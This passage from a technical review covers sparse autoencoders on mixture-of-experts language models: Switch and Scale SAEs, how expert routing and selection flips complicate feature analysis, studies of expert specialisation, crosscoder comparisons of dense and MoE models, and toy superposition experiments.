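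The low error isn't evidence that MoE models are unusually easy to reconstruct either. Mudide and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a dense model with the same d of 768, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. That SAE had twice as many latents and twice the k, so the two figures don't show which model is easier to reconstruct, but they do show that an explained variance near 98% is not unusual at this size.

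### SAEs that are themselves built from experts

"MoE SAE" can mean an ordinary SAE trained on an MoE language model, like those in the previous table. Some researchers also use the name for an SAE that itself consists of experts, whatever language model it is trained on. One example is the Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues, which they tested only on two dense models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

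A Switch SAE divides its n latents equally among J small SAEs. For each activation vector, a router computes

p = softmax(W_router(x − b_router))

and sends the vector to the small SAE with the highest probability. If that is number i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = p_i · SAE_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre

Choosing the highest value provides no gradient, so the router gets its gradient from the multiplication by p_i. Mudide and colleagues also add a balancing loss of the same form as the one used in MoE language models. The router learns only to reduce the SAE's own error, and it would have no access to the language model's experts even if that model were an MoE.

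With J small SAEs, each vector passes through n/J latents instead of n, and training takes about 6(Jd + 2nd/J) operations per vector. For GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents and 32 small SAEs, this is 7.2 million operations, compared with 226 million for an ordinary SAE. Splitting the SAE also shrinks the encoder's first multiplication, the step that sparse GPU routines can't speed up. With eight small SAEs, the upper bound on training compute for the wide SAEs on Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall from about 26 times the compute needed to run the model to just over 3 times.

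Whether the Switch SAE design helps depends on what is held constant. Mudide and colleagues first held compute constant by giving each of a Switch SAE's two, four or eight component SAEs as many latents as an entire ordinary SAE. The Switch SAEs had lower error than TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs at the same L0. In a separate test with k = 32, they could often match an ordinary SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

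At equal total width, however, the Switch SAEs do worse than the TopK SAE, probably because they duplicate latents. Suppose 1,000 features occur in all kinds of text, and the Switch SAE has eight small SAEs of 3,072 latents each. Each small SAE needs its own copy of the 1,000 features, which takes 8,000 latents in total, so the Switch SAE can represent only 17,576 distinct features instead of 24,576. With 128 small SAEs of 192 latents each, no small SAE could hold all 1,000.

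The penalty depends on where the SAE is trained. The table compares a TopK SAE with a Switch SAE of the same width at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with k = 64 and eight small SAEs:

| Point in the layer | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
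| Feed-forward output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |

The penalty is small on the residual stream, and it shrank as the dictionaries grew. A Switch SAE is therefore most attractive for very wide dictionaries on the residual stream. Mudide and colleagues did not test steering or tracing computations. Duplicate features could make both harder, because a researcher would have to find and edit every copy of a feature.

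Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, try to remove the duplicates with Scale SAE. Their router activates several small SAEs for each vector and keeps only the k largest activations across all of them. One small SAE can then represent a common feature while another adds specialised latents. They also split each small SAE's encoder directions into their average and their deviations from it, and let training strengthen the deviations, which makes the latents more distinct.

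One paper reports that its SAE, which is built from small expert SAEs, has 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% fewer near-duplicate latents than earlier SAEs of this kind. Activating two experts instead of one gave most of the improvement, and activating more added little. All the training was on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

Xu and colleagues also found that the Switch SAE failed to beat an ordinary TopK SAE at equal compute, which contradicts the original result from Mudide and colleagues. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues gave each small SAE only 768 latents, compared with 24,576 in the original work. With so few latents, common features could fill most of every small SAE and leave little room for other features.

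The same choice weakens the comparison between Scale SAE and ordinary SAEs. To equalise compute, Xu and colleagues limited the TopK SAE to 768 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, while Scale SAE had 24,576 in total. Scale SAE reduced the error by 37% to 43% relative to the best alternative at L0 values from 32 to 128. That is a real advantage when compute is fixed, but researchers would normally use an ordinary SAE with far more than 768 latents. For a team with enough compute to train the full width, an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents is a more relevant comparison.

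## How expert routing complicates feature analysis

An SAE's equations are the same for dense and MoE models, but a latent's role is harder to determine in an MoE model. The latent's effect depends on which experts receive it, editing the latent can change which experts the router selects, and each expert processes only a fraction of the text.

### One latent, many experts

Suppose a researcher adds a small multiple α of a latent's decoder direction d to the vector x that enters an MoE layer. If the router still selects the same experts, the layer's output changes by about

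α Σ g_i J_i d + Σ Δg_i E_i(x), summed over the m selected experts

The matrix J_i describes how expert i's output responds to small changes in its input, and Δg_i is the change in that expert's routing weight. In a dense layer, the output changes by αJd. J also varies between tokens in a dense layer because the layer is non-linear, but every token passes through the same parameters. In an MoE layer, the parameters can also differ between tokens.

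For example, suppose that one unit of the latent makes expert 1 raise the score of some output word by 2, has no effect on expert 2, and makes expert 3 lower the score by 1. With the weights fixed at 0.73 and 0.27, the score rises by 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 for a token that goes to experts 1 and 2, and falls by 0.73 for a token that goes to experts 3 and 2. If the two kinds of token are equally common, the average effect is an increase of about 0.37, which doesn't match the effect on either kind. Researchers who measure a latent's effect on an MoE model should therefore break the results down by the experts selected.

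A shared expert and the residual stream both limit this variation. The shared expert applies the same weights to every token. The added vector stays in the residual stream, where later attention layers and the final output matrix can use it whichever experts the router selects.

### Selection jumps

A router selects experts by rank, so a small change in its scores usually leaves the selection the same but occasionally replaces an expert. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.95 and −1, and m = 2, the layer returns 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). If expert 3's score then rises by 0.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the layer returns 0.72 E₁(x) + 0.28 E₃(x).

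Gradients do not show this. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) points out that in designs that rescale the selected weights to sum to one, the language model's prediction loss depends on the router only through those weights. The gradient with respect to expert 3's score is therefore zero, even though the expert is only 0.05 away from selection. A method that ranks latents by their gradients would miss a latent whose main effect is to bring in expert 3.

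Results from steering with a small α can't be extrapolated to a large one, because the larger intervention can change which experts the router selects. If a latent's direction closes the gap between two experts' router scores by 0.1 per unit of α, and the gap is 0.5, steering changes the selection at α = 6 but not at α = 4. To isolate this effect, an experimenter can run the edited model once normally and once with the original expert selection forced on every layer. The difference between the runs is the part due to changed routing.

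The jump is smaller when more experts are active. Of the m selected experts, the one that drops out normally has the lowest weight, which can't exceed 1/m, or 0.125 for m = 8. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception because its balancing bias affects the ranking but not the weights, so the expert that drops out may have a larger weight than some that stay.

Lasy and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by attributing a different quantity. For each expert they define a routing margin:

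margin_i = h_i − τ_i

Here h_i is expert i's score and τ_i is the m-th highest score among the other experts. In the example, expert 2 has a margin of 0.05 and expert 3 has a margin of −0.05. The margin changes smoothly as an expert approaches selection, so its gradient is informative whether or not the expert is selected. The estimated contribution of latent f, with activation z_f and decoder direction d_f, is z_f d_f · ∇margin_i. This estimate leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error and the possibility that removing the latent changes which expert's score is used as τ_i.

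### When an SAE's error changes the experts

The same sensitivity affects tests that replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction. There appears to be no published measurement of how often SAE errors change which experts are selected, so the size of the problem has to be derived.

Suppose the router's input has norm 10 and a mean of zero, and the reconstruction has an FVU of 0.1. The squared error is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the error vector e has norm 3.16. The gap between experts a and b is (w_a − w_b) · x, where w_a and w_b are their rows in the router's matrix. If w_a − w_b has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.02 with e, the gap moves by

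3.16 × 0.02 = 0.063

An expert that led by 0.05 would now trail by 0.013 and lose its place, provided that the error points against it.

Two unrelated directions in a stream of 2,000 to 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so an error with no particular alignment to the router can cause this flip. The shift grows with the square root of the FVU. The gap would move by 0.017 at the lowest FVU that Lasy and colleagues report for OLMoE (0.007) and by 0.093 at the highest (0.218).

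Flips are more frequent when more tokens have nearly equal scores for the last selected expert and the first rejected one. If the gap between those scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the shifts followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.063, about 2.5% of tokens would change an expert at that layer. If 20 later layers each changed the selection at this rate, independently, about 40% of tokens would pass through at least one different expert. The even spread is hypothetical, and real gaps could be much smaller or larger. Scores near the cutoff are probably closer together with 128 experts than with eight. This would make flips more common in sparsely routed models, though each flip would change a smaller share of the output.

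SAE errors also have structure, which could make flips more or less frequent. An error that only shortens x scales every score by the same factor, so it can't reorder the experts if the router has no bias terms. An error that omits a feature the router relies on would do much more harm. At a cosine similarity of 0.2, the gap in the example moves by 0.63.

On an MoE model, a loss-recovered score combines two kinds of damage from the SAE's reconstruction error e. While the router selects the same experts, small errors damage the predictions roughly in proportion to ‖e‖², and so to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Errors can also cause flips, where the router selects different experts. The number of flips grows in proportion to ‖e‖, and each flip does a certain amount of damage however small the error that caused it. Halving the FVU would therefore halve the first kind of damage but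 reduce flip damage by only 29%. If flips account for much of the total, a better reconstruction improves an MoE model's predictions less than it would a dense model's. Forcing the model to use its original experts when the reconstruction is spliced in would separate the two kinds of damage.

Changing which experts are selected at one layer could also affect the routers at later layers. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted a router's scores from the experts selected at earlier layers. In OLMoE, extending the history from one layer to eleven raised the R² (the share of variance explained) from 0.599 to 0.665. In JetMoE, another MoE model, four layers of history raised R² by 0.14 and 0.21 at two depths. Selections before the most recent one therefore help predict later selections. But this correlation could arise because all the routers respond to the same lasting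 properties of the token. Li and colleagues didn't test whether changing one selection changes the next.

### One expert's share of the tokens

Training an SAE on a single expert's output avoids some of these difficulties, but the training data then includes only tokens the router sent to that expert. This selection can create correlations that don't exist in the text as a whole.

Suppose features A and B are independent, each present on 10% of tokens, and the router sends a token to an expert exactly when at least one of them is present. The expert then receives 19% of all tokens. Among those with B, 10% also have A, as in the full text, but every token without B has A. A and B are therefore strongly negatively correlated in the expert's input. If an SAE for this expert has too low an L0, it might mix a negative amount of one feature into the latent for the other, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's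 toy experiments.

An experimenter can compute an expert's output on tokens the router never sends it, but training did not optimize that output, so it need not be useful. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of when an accurate MoE model also gives accurate estimates of its individual experts, describes a tradeoff in how many experts to activate. Activating fewer makes their contributions easier to tell apart on a given input, but it changes how much one can learn about each expert across all inputs. A description of an expert is therefore safest when limited to the tokens that expert receives.

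### One domain or many fragments

These problems would be easier to manage if each expert handled one domain, such as medicine or law, because knowing the selected experts would then help a researcher predict a latent's effect. Lasy and colleagues call the idea that experts specialise this way the domain specialisation hypothesis. Their alternative, the superposed specialisation hypothesis, is that each expert covers a disjoint set of unrelated, fine-grained features.

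Lasy and colleagues' hypotheses concern what they call micro-domains, such as anatomy and diseases within medicine. A layer has far fewer experts than text has micro-domains, so most experts have to handle several. The router could give an expert similar micro-domains or dissimilar ones, and Lasy and colleagues offer two arguments for dissimilar ones.

The interference argument extends superposition from neurons to experts. An expert can handle C++ code and recipes with the same weights and little interference, because few tokens involve both. Anatomy and diseases occur together more often, so they would interfere. The co-occurrence premise is plausible, but the argument covers only the drawback of putting related features together. Related features may also need similar computations, and an expert that handled them together could perform the shared part once.

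Separating features into different experts doesn't remove all interference. An ordinary MoE model adds the selected experts' outputs to the same stream, so two co-occurring features in different experts can still interfere. In a toy task with 128 binary features in eight clusters, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) prevents this by giving each of eight experts its own 16 coordinates of the stream to write to.

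The load-balancing argument is that when training computes the balancing loss on a batch with only a few documents, the router has to spread each document's tokens over all the experts. Even if a whole document is about medicine, its tokens can't all go to a medical expert.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect of load balancing by comparing balancing within a micro-batch, the few sequences that one group of processors handles at a time, with balancing over the whole global batch. Most open training frameworks computed the load-balancing term within a micro-batch. With micro-batch balancing, the model used its experts at similar rates on literature, code and mathematics, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

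Balancing over the larger batch also improved the models. On a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 sequences instead of 4 lowered average perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04. Qiu and colleagues got 8.04 again when they balanced over a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, so the harm comes from having too few different documents rather than too few tokens.

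Whether load balancing forces an even spread across experts within each document depends on the model. It applies to OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens from many documents but balanced over micro-batches. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that the bias method DeepSeek-V3 relies on can balance experts almost optimally over the training data as a whole, so it need not force an even spread within each document. But Qiu and colleagues found that this method, too, gave worse perplexity when it used micro-batch counts (8.52 against 8.08).

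Even where the premise holds, the argument rules out only experts that specialize in topics. An expert that processed the prepositions in every document would satisfy the load-balancing term and still have a coherent role.

### Predicting and describing expert selection

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues developed, uses SAE latents as stand-ins for micro-domains. It has three steps:

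1. Rank the latents by how much more they contribute to an expert's margin when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't. Assign each latent to at most one expert, and keep the 45 highest-ranked for each.
2. For each latent, collect passages where it is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where it is active but the router doesn't.
3. Give these passages to a language model, which writes one description of when the router selects the expert.

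To test whether each expert covers a single coherent domain, researchers took each expert's top 20 latents, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one domain, its latents should fall in one cluster. They fell in 11.3 clusters on average at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE, while randomly chosen latents would fall in about 16.6. Experts therefore seem more coherent than a random collection of latents but far from limited to a single topic.

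Both reference points are rough. A domain such as medicine might span several of the 50 clusters, so the value of 1 is a very strict prediction. The value of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If five of the clusters held half of all latents, random choice would give about 13, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison. Assigning each latent to only one expert may also add variety, since a latent relevant to one expert can be assigned to another.

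Lasy and colleagues looked directly for experts that specialize by topic, running gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, including computer code, scientific papers and legal text. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received each source's tokens at or below that source's share of the text. This is evidence against experts specializing in broad subjects, but it doesn't test whether they specialize in grammatical roles, which would appear in every source.

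Active latents predicted expert selection better than the current token alone did. A logistic regression for each expert, trained on the active latents from about a million tokens, reached an F1 averaged over experts of 0.73 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 at layer 11 of OLMoE. A lookup table based on the current token reached 0.30 and 0.56.

This F1 score is weak evidence about flips because the latents don't include what the attention layer adds before the router, and the regression is a new classifier rather than the model's own router.

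Results varied widely between layers of gpt-oss-20b. The coordinate probe in the table takes as input the 128 largest coordinates of the residual stream instead of latents. Lasy and colleagues call it a neuron probe.

| Layer | Latents, k = 64 | Latents, k = 128 | Coordinate probe | Token lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.569 | 0.519 | 0.472 |
| 8 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.442 |
| 12 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.296 |
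| 16 | 0.297 | 0.439 | 0.559 | 0.343 |
| 20 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.630 | 0.369 |

At layer 16, the coordinate probe beats both SAEs, and the SAE with k = 64 does worse than the token lookup. Raising k from 64 to 128 improves F1 more there than at the other layers, which fits Lasy and colleagues' suspicion that the layer's high FVU causes the poor results. But layer 4 has the lowest FVU and the second-lowest F1 at k = 128. Across the five layers, the correlation between FVU and F1 is only about −0.3, so reconstruction error can't fully explain the differences in F1.

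The coordinate probe is a fair test of which sparse description is better, but it doesn't show that predicting routing requires an SAE. The router is a linear map of the normalised residual stream, so a linear probe on all the coordinates would be a stronger baseline.

Lasy and colleagues also varied how many of the 128 active latents the regression could use on each token. At layer 20, F1 rose from 0.28 with one latent to 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with all 128. At layer 12, F1 was only 0.27 with eight latents and did not reach 0.63 until the regression used 32. These results show that routing information is spread over many latents. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that unrelated concepts jointly determine routing, but the curve would look similar if the SAE had split a single domain into many latents.

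The written descriptions are the more practical result. Lasy and colleagues tested them with a form of detection scoring, in which a language model judges whether the router selected the expert at the highlighted tokens. Only 15% of the passages were positive examples, close to the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives in these models. The scores are average F1:

| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
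|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token lookup | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than the token lookup on gpt-oss-20b, according to the October 2026 version of the paper. The figure was 57% in an earlier abstract by Lasy and colleagues. Some of the gain comes simply from having a language model write a description. Without latents, descriptions based on either frequent token pairs or whole passages scored 0.42. Using latents raised the score to 0.49.

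Unlike routing prediction, the description scores hardly depend on k, averaging 0.495 at k = 64 and 0.492 at k = 128. Layer 16's scores aren't unusually low either. Using more latents per expert improves the description but lengthens it. Going from 25 to 45 latents added about 90 tokens and only 0.03 to the score.

On 150 examples, the scoring model agreed with people 86% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. The scoring is therefore about as reliable as human judgement, and a score of 0.49 reflects mediocre descriptions more than scoring errors. The descriptions often combine unrelated contexts, such as C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs.

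### Expert labels from strong outputs

Herbst and colleagues describe each expert as a specialist in a fine-grained task, though they agree that experts don't specialize in broad subjects. An expert at layer 15 of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One at layer 1 continues chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine", and one at layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran.

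Their method starts from the expert's output instead of SAE latents. They measure the expert's contribution to the residual stream on each token as g_i ‖E_i(x)‖, the length of its output times its routing weight, and collect the 40 sequences where this value peaks highest. A language model is given 20 of these sequences, along with the words that the expert's output makes more likely, and writes a one-sentence label. Another model then uses the label to try to pick out ten more of the top sequences when they are mixed with ten from other experts. Across selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, most experts had an F1 above 0.8 on this test.

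The gap between 0.8 and RouterInterp's 0.49 is partly due to the share of positive examples in each test. Half of Herbst and colleagues' examples are positive, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.26 in RouterInterp's test, where 15% are positive. RouterInterp's average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.7 on a balanced set.

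The matching rule and the choice of examples widen the gap further. Herbst and colleagues' scorer accepts a rough fit, while the RouterInterp scorer requires the highlighted token and its context to match a specific pattern. Herbst and colleagues also draw their positive examples from the expert's strongest outputs, where a dominant use is easiest to recognise. RouterInterp's test includes any token that the router sends to the expert, even if the expert's output is close to zero.

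Lasy and colleagues removed these differences by running the strongest-output method on their own test. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The labels therefore seem to describe where an expert has its largest effect and to miss much of what the router sends it. A one-sentence label can also hold less detail than a description built from 45 latents.

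Herbst and colleagues tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts by writing new prompts based on each label. In most cases, the matching expert was the largest contributor to the predicted word or at least among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for the labels, because the router selects only 8 of OLMoE's 64 experts and would leave out a randomly chosen one 87.5% of the time. The results on each expert's own prompts support the labels, but they can't reveal the expert's other uses, because the prompts were written from its label.

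They also measured how far the words that an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, found that experts in late layers looked far more specialised with 5,000, and concluded that these experts perform narrow tasks. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself. Merging clusters can never increase this kind of divergence, so using finer clusters tends to give any expert a higher score.

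One of their failed labels suggests how both views could be partly right. An expert at layer 11 of OLMoE was labelled "common abbreviations" because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but only 30% of the test passages could be recognised from that label. The expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and "An" to "Answers", and supplied the colon after the drive letter in a file path. These contexts have no subject in common, and latents for them would probably fall in different clusters, but the expert's function in all of them is to finish a string from its first characters.

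The cluster count is based on what latents describe, not what the expert does with them, so it can't distinguish an expert that does many unrelated jobs from one that does the same job in many settings. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the computation they need. Their example of preprocessor directives and spices is hard to explain as one job, but nobody has systematically tested how many experts resemble it.

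### Specialisation depends on training

Neither account has to hold for every MoE model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model whose experts do follow topics. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document to pick a pool of experts, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The pool's size varies at random between documents. The training data need no topic labels, because tokens in the same document usually share a topic.

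Wang and colleagues compared EMO, which has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, with a standard MoE model they trained with the same architecture and data. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. The standard model's clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. In EMO, most tokens from a document fell in the same cluster.

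When Wang and colleagues kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, EMO's accuracy on tests in that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, while the standard model's fell by over 10. The full EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard one on some benchmarks, including school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%), so the topic structure may slightly reduce performance.

Wang and colleagues had to balance the load on EMO's experts over the global batch, because balancing it over micro-batches conflicted with the document pools and made training unstable. The standard model apparently used global balancing too, since they list micro-batch balancing among OLMoE's outdated features. If so, removing the pressure to spread each document over all experts was not enough to produce topic clusters like EMO's, and load balancing explains only part of how ordinary experts specialise.

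Both models are public, so anyone can use them to test the cluster count directly. If an SAE is trained on each with the same n and k, the latents for EMO's experts should come from fewer clusters than the other model's. If the counts were equal, the measure would be missing a difference in specialisation that is clear from the routing.

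## Whether mixture-of-experts models hold fewer or cleaner features

An SAE arguably needs a larger dictionary for an MoE model than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it presumably stores more knowledge and represents more features than a dense 3-billion-parameter model. Its experts add those features to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the residual stream needs about one latent per feature, so its dictionary has to grow with the number of features.

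But more parameters don't guarantee more features. Several experts may store the same knowledge, and designers add shared experts to reduce this duplication. New knowledge can also reuse old features. A model that learns the capital of Burkina Faso may already have features for the country and the city, and gain only a link between them. The argument also holds only when the two models have equal active parameters. A dense model with 30 billion parameters has as much room for knowledge as the MoE model.

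Features inside an expert may not reach the residual stream. Some of the expert's neurons may compute intermediate results, and its output may only strengthen or weaken directions that other layers already use. All the experts write to the same d-dimensional stream, so if they added many more features than a dense layer does, those features would overlap more, which creates pressure during training to limit their number.

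Whether extra features call for a larger dictionary depends on how often they occur. Both models read the same kind of text, so they need much the same common features, and the MoE model's extra knowledge is probably about rare things. Suppose it has a million extra features, each present on one token in 100 million. Together they appear on one token in 100. If a typical token has 50 features of equal strength, the extra ones account for about 0.02% of the total squared length. An SAE of ordinary size would have no latents for them, but leaving them out would barely change its error. Someone who wanted a latent for each of them would need about 100 million live latents, by the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

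Existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. Gao and colleagues found that larger models related to GPT-4 needed more latents, but they tested only one architecture. The Qwen team chose wider dictionaries for its MoE models but didn't measure whether the extra width was needed. A direct test would train a dense and an MoE model on the same data and plot SAE error against the number of latents (n) for both, at several values of k, the number of latents active per token. No such curves appear to have been published. The closest existing work trains a single dictionary on a dense and an MoE model together.

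### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can reconstruct two models' activations from one set of latents, just as it can reconstruct several layers of one model. The experimenter runs the same text through a dense and an MoE model and records a pair of vectors, x_D and x_M, for each token. The crosscoder computes one list of latent activations z from the pair and decodes it twice (leaving out the offsets):

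x̂_D = W_D z

x̂_M = W_M z

Training reduces the sum of the two squared errors. Each latent i has one decoder vector for the dense model and another for the MoE model. If only the dense model has the corresponding feature, writing anything into the MoE reconstruction would add error, so the latent's MoE vector should shrink towards zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors therefore give a measure of which model a latent belongs to:

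Δ_i = ½ [ (‖W_D,i‖ − ‖W_M,i‖) / max(‖W_D,i‖, ‖W_M,i‖) + 1 ]

A value of 0 means the latent writes only to the MoE model, 1 means it writes only to the dense model, and 0.5 means the two vectors have equal length.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense and an MoE model with five layers each and equal active parameters. They trained both models for two epochs on about 1 billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. Their BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on the third layer's output, explained about 87% of the variance.

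| Group | Δ | Latents | Share | How often they fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% | more than shared latents |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% | |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% | less than shared latents |

The dense model has about 3.5 times as many latents of its own as the MoE model, the opposite of what the larger-dictionary argument predicts. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model's representations are more specialised and the dense model's more general-purpose. But a latent that fires on more tokens is usually broader, so the firing rates suggest that the dense-only latents are the specialised ones.

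The counts are sensitive to the cutoffs and to the scale of the activations. The cutoffs are lenient, since Δ reaches 0.7 when the MoE vector is 60% as long as the dense one, so a "dense-only" latent may still contribute a good deal to the MoE reconstruction. The paper also doesn't mention rescaling the two models' activations to a common size. If the dense model's vectors were twice as long throughout, a feature of equal importance in both models would get a Δ of 0.75 and count as dense-only. When researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, Δ usually has three peaks, with clear gaps for placing the cutoffs. Δ had no such peaks here, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts.

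The shared group is the least convincing. When Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder, many latents counted as shared although their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the method overestimates what the models have in common. They then reserved some latents as shared, forcing each to use the same decoder vector for both models and giving it a smaller sparsity penalty. Those latents have a similarity of about 1 by design, but most others in the shared range still don't, and some have a similarity of about −1.

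However, low similarity between decoder vectors is ambiguous. Models trained separately from scratch have no common coordinate system, because a model works equally well with its whole residual stream rotated. A latent could therefore represent the same concept in both models and still have unrelated decoder vectors, so there is little reason to force the vectors to be equal.

The opposite directions may be a side effect of that constraint. Suppose a reserved latent adds v to both reconstructions, and another latent adds v to the dense one and −v to the MoE one. When both fire at equal strength, their contributions add to 2v in the dense reconstruction and cancel in the MoE reconstruction. Together they represent something that only the dense model has, yet the measure counts both latents as shared. Nobody has checked how many latents work this way.

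The result also depended on tuning. Earlier work had set the penalty on reserved latents to between 0.1 and 0.2 times the penalty on the rest. That ratio gave poor reconstructions here, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7 to tell the models apart. They did not examine what the latents respond to, and they name this as the next step. The study used a single pair of models and one final crosscoder, so it's unclear how much the counts would vary between random seeds.

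The study therefore does not support the larger-dictionary argument and is only weak evidence against it. Five-layer models trained on a billion tokens are also poorly suited to testing for extra knowledge, because such a small training set contains few rare facts for the additional parameters to store.

### Superposition in toy experts

In theory, MoE models may have cleaner features because a router can assign features that rarely occur together to different experts, so they don't need to share neurons.

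Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by extending the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. Expert e multiplies the list by a matrix W_e, which compresses it into w numbers, and then tries to restore the list with the transpose of W_e and a ReLU. The router picks m of the E experts and adds up their restored lists, weighted by its scores. The main comparison has 100 features of equal importance, and every model has 20 hidden dimensions in total:

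| Model | Experts (E) | Dimensions per expert (w) | Active experts (m) | m/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| MoE | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| MoE | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| MoE | 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension:

(1/m) Σ p_e ‖W_e‖² / w, summed over all experts

‖W_e‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_e, and each fully represented feature adds about 1 to it. The factor p_e describes how much the model uses expert e. A value above 1 means the model represents more features than it has dimensions. The dense model had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts rose.

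The trend among the MoE models is hard to trust because the paper defines p_e as the probability that expert e is used, but also equates it with the expert's average weight after rescaling. The probabilities would sum to m and the weights to 1, so dividing by m is right only for the probabilities. If the paper used the weights, the result would be too small by a factor of 2 for the ten-expert model and 5 for the twenty-expert model, the two that look cleanest. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model isn't affected, since m is 1 in both.

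The abstract attributes the effect to routing sparsity, but m/E is nearly constant across the three MoE models, while the number and size of the experts vary. A second set of experiments, with two or three features, did make routing sparser by keeping one expert active at a time and raising E from 1 to as many as the number of features. Superposition mostly fell, but each expert kept its full size, so the models with more experts also had more total capacity. Neither set of experiments separates the effect of sparser routing from that of the other changes.

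The toy MoE models had less superposition but reconstructed their inputs less accurately. At equal total parameters, the dense model's reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower at every level of feature sparsity, although the difference shrank with more experts. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense model represented ten features and the MoE model eight, so the toy MoE models are cleaner partly because they represent fewer features.

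MoE models still have some superposition. Across 100 ordinarily initialised models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition. An MoE model can avoid superposition entirely if every possible combination of active features has its own expert, but with 100 features and at most five active, that takes about 75 million experts.

The toy model's main limitation as a guide to SAEs on the residual stream is that it keeps different experts' features apart. Each expert compresses features into its own private dimensions, so features in different experts can't interfere when only one expert runs. The restored list also has a separate place for every feature. A language model has no such list, and its experts all write to the same residual stream, where their features can still interfere.

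### Probes on expert neurons

Herbst and colleagues looked for cleaner representations in full-sized models, using sparse probes on neurons instead of SAE latents. A model represents a concept cleanly if the probe can identify it from one neuron, and less cleanly if the concept is spread across dozens. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts from four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text.

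For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They trained probes with 1 to 64 neurons on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the F1 of the best layer or expert. For each expert, they used only the tokens routed to it.

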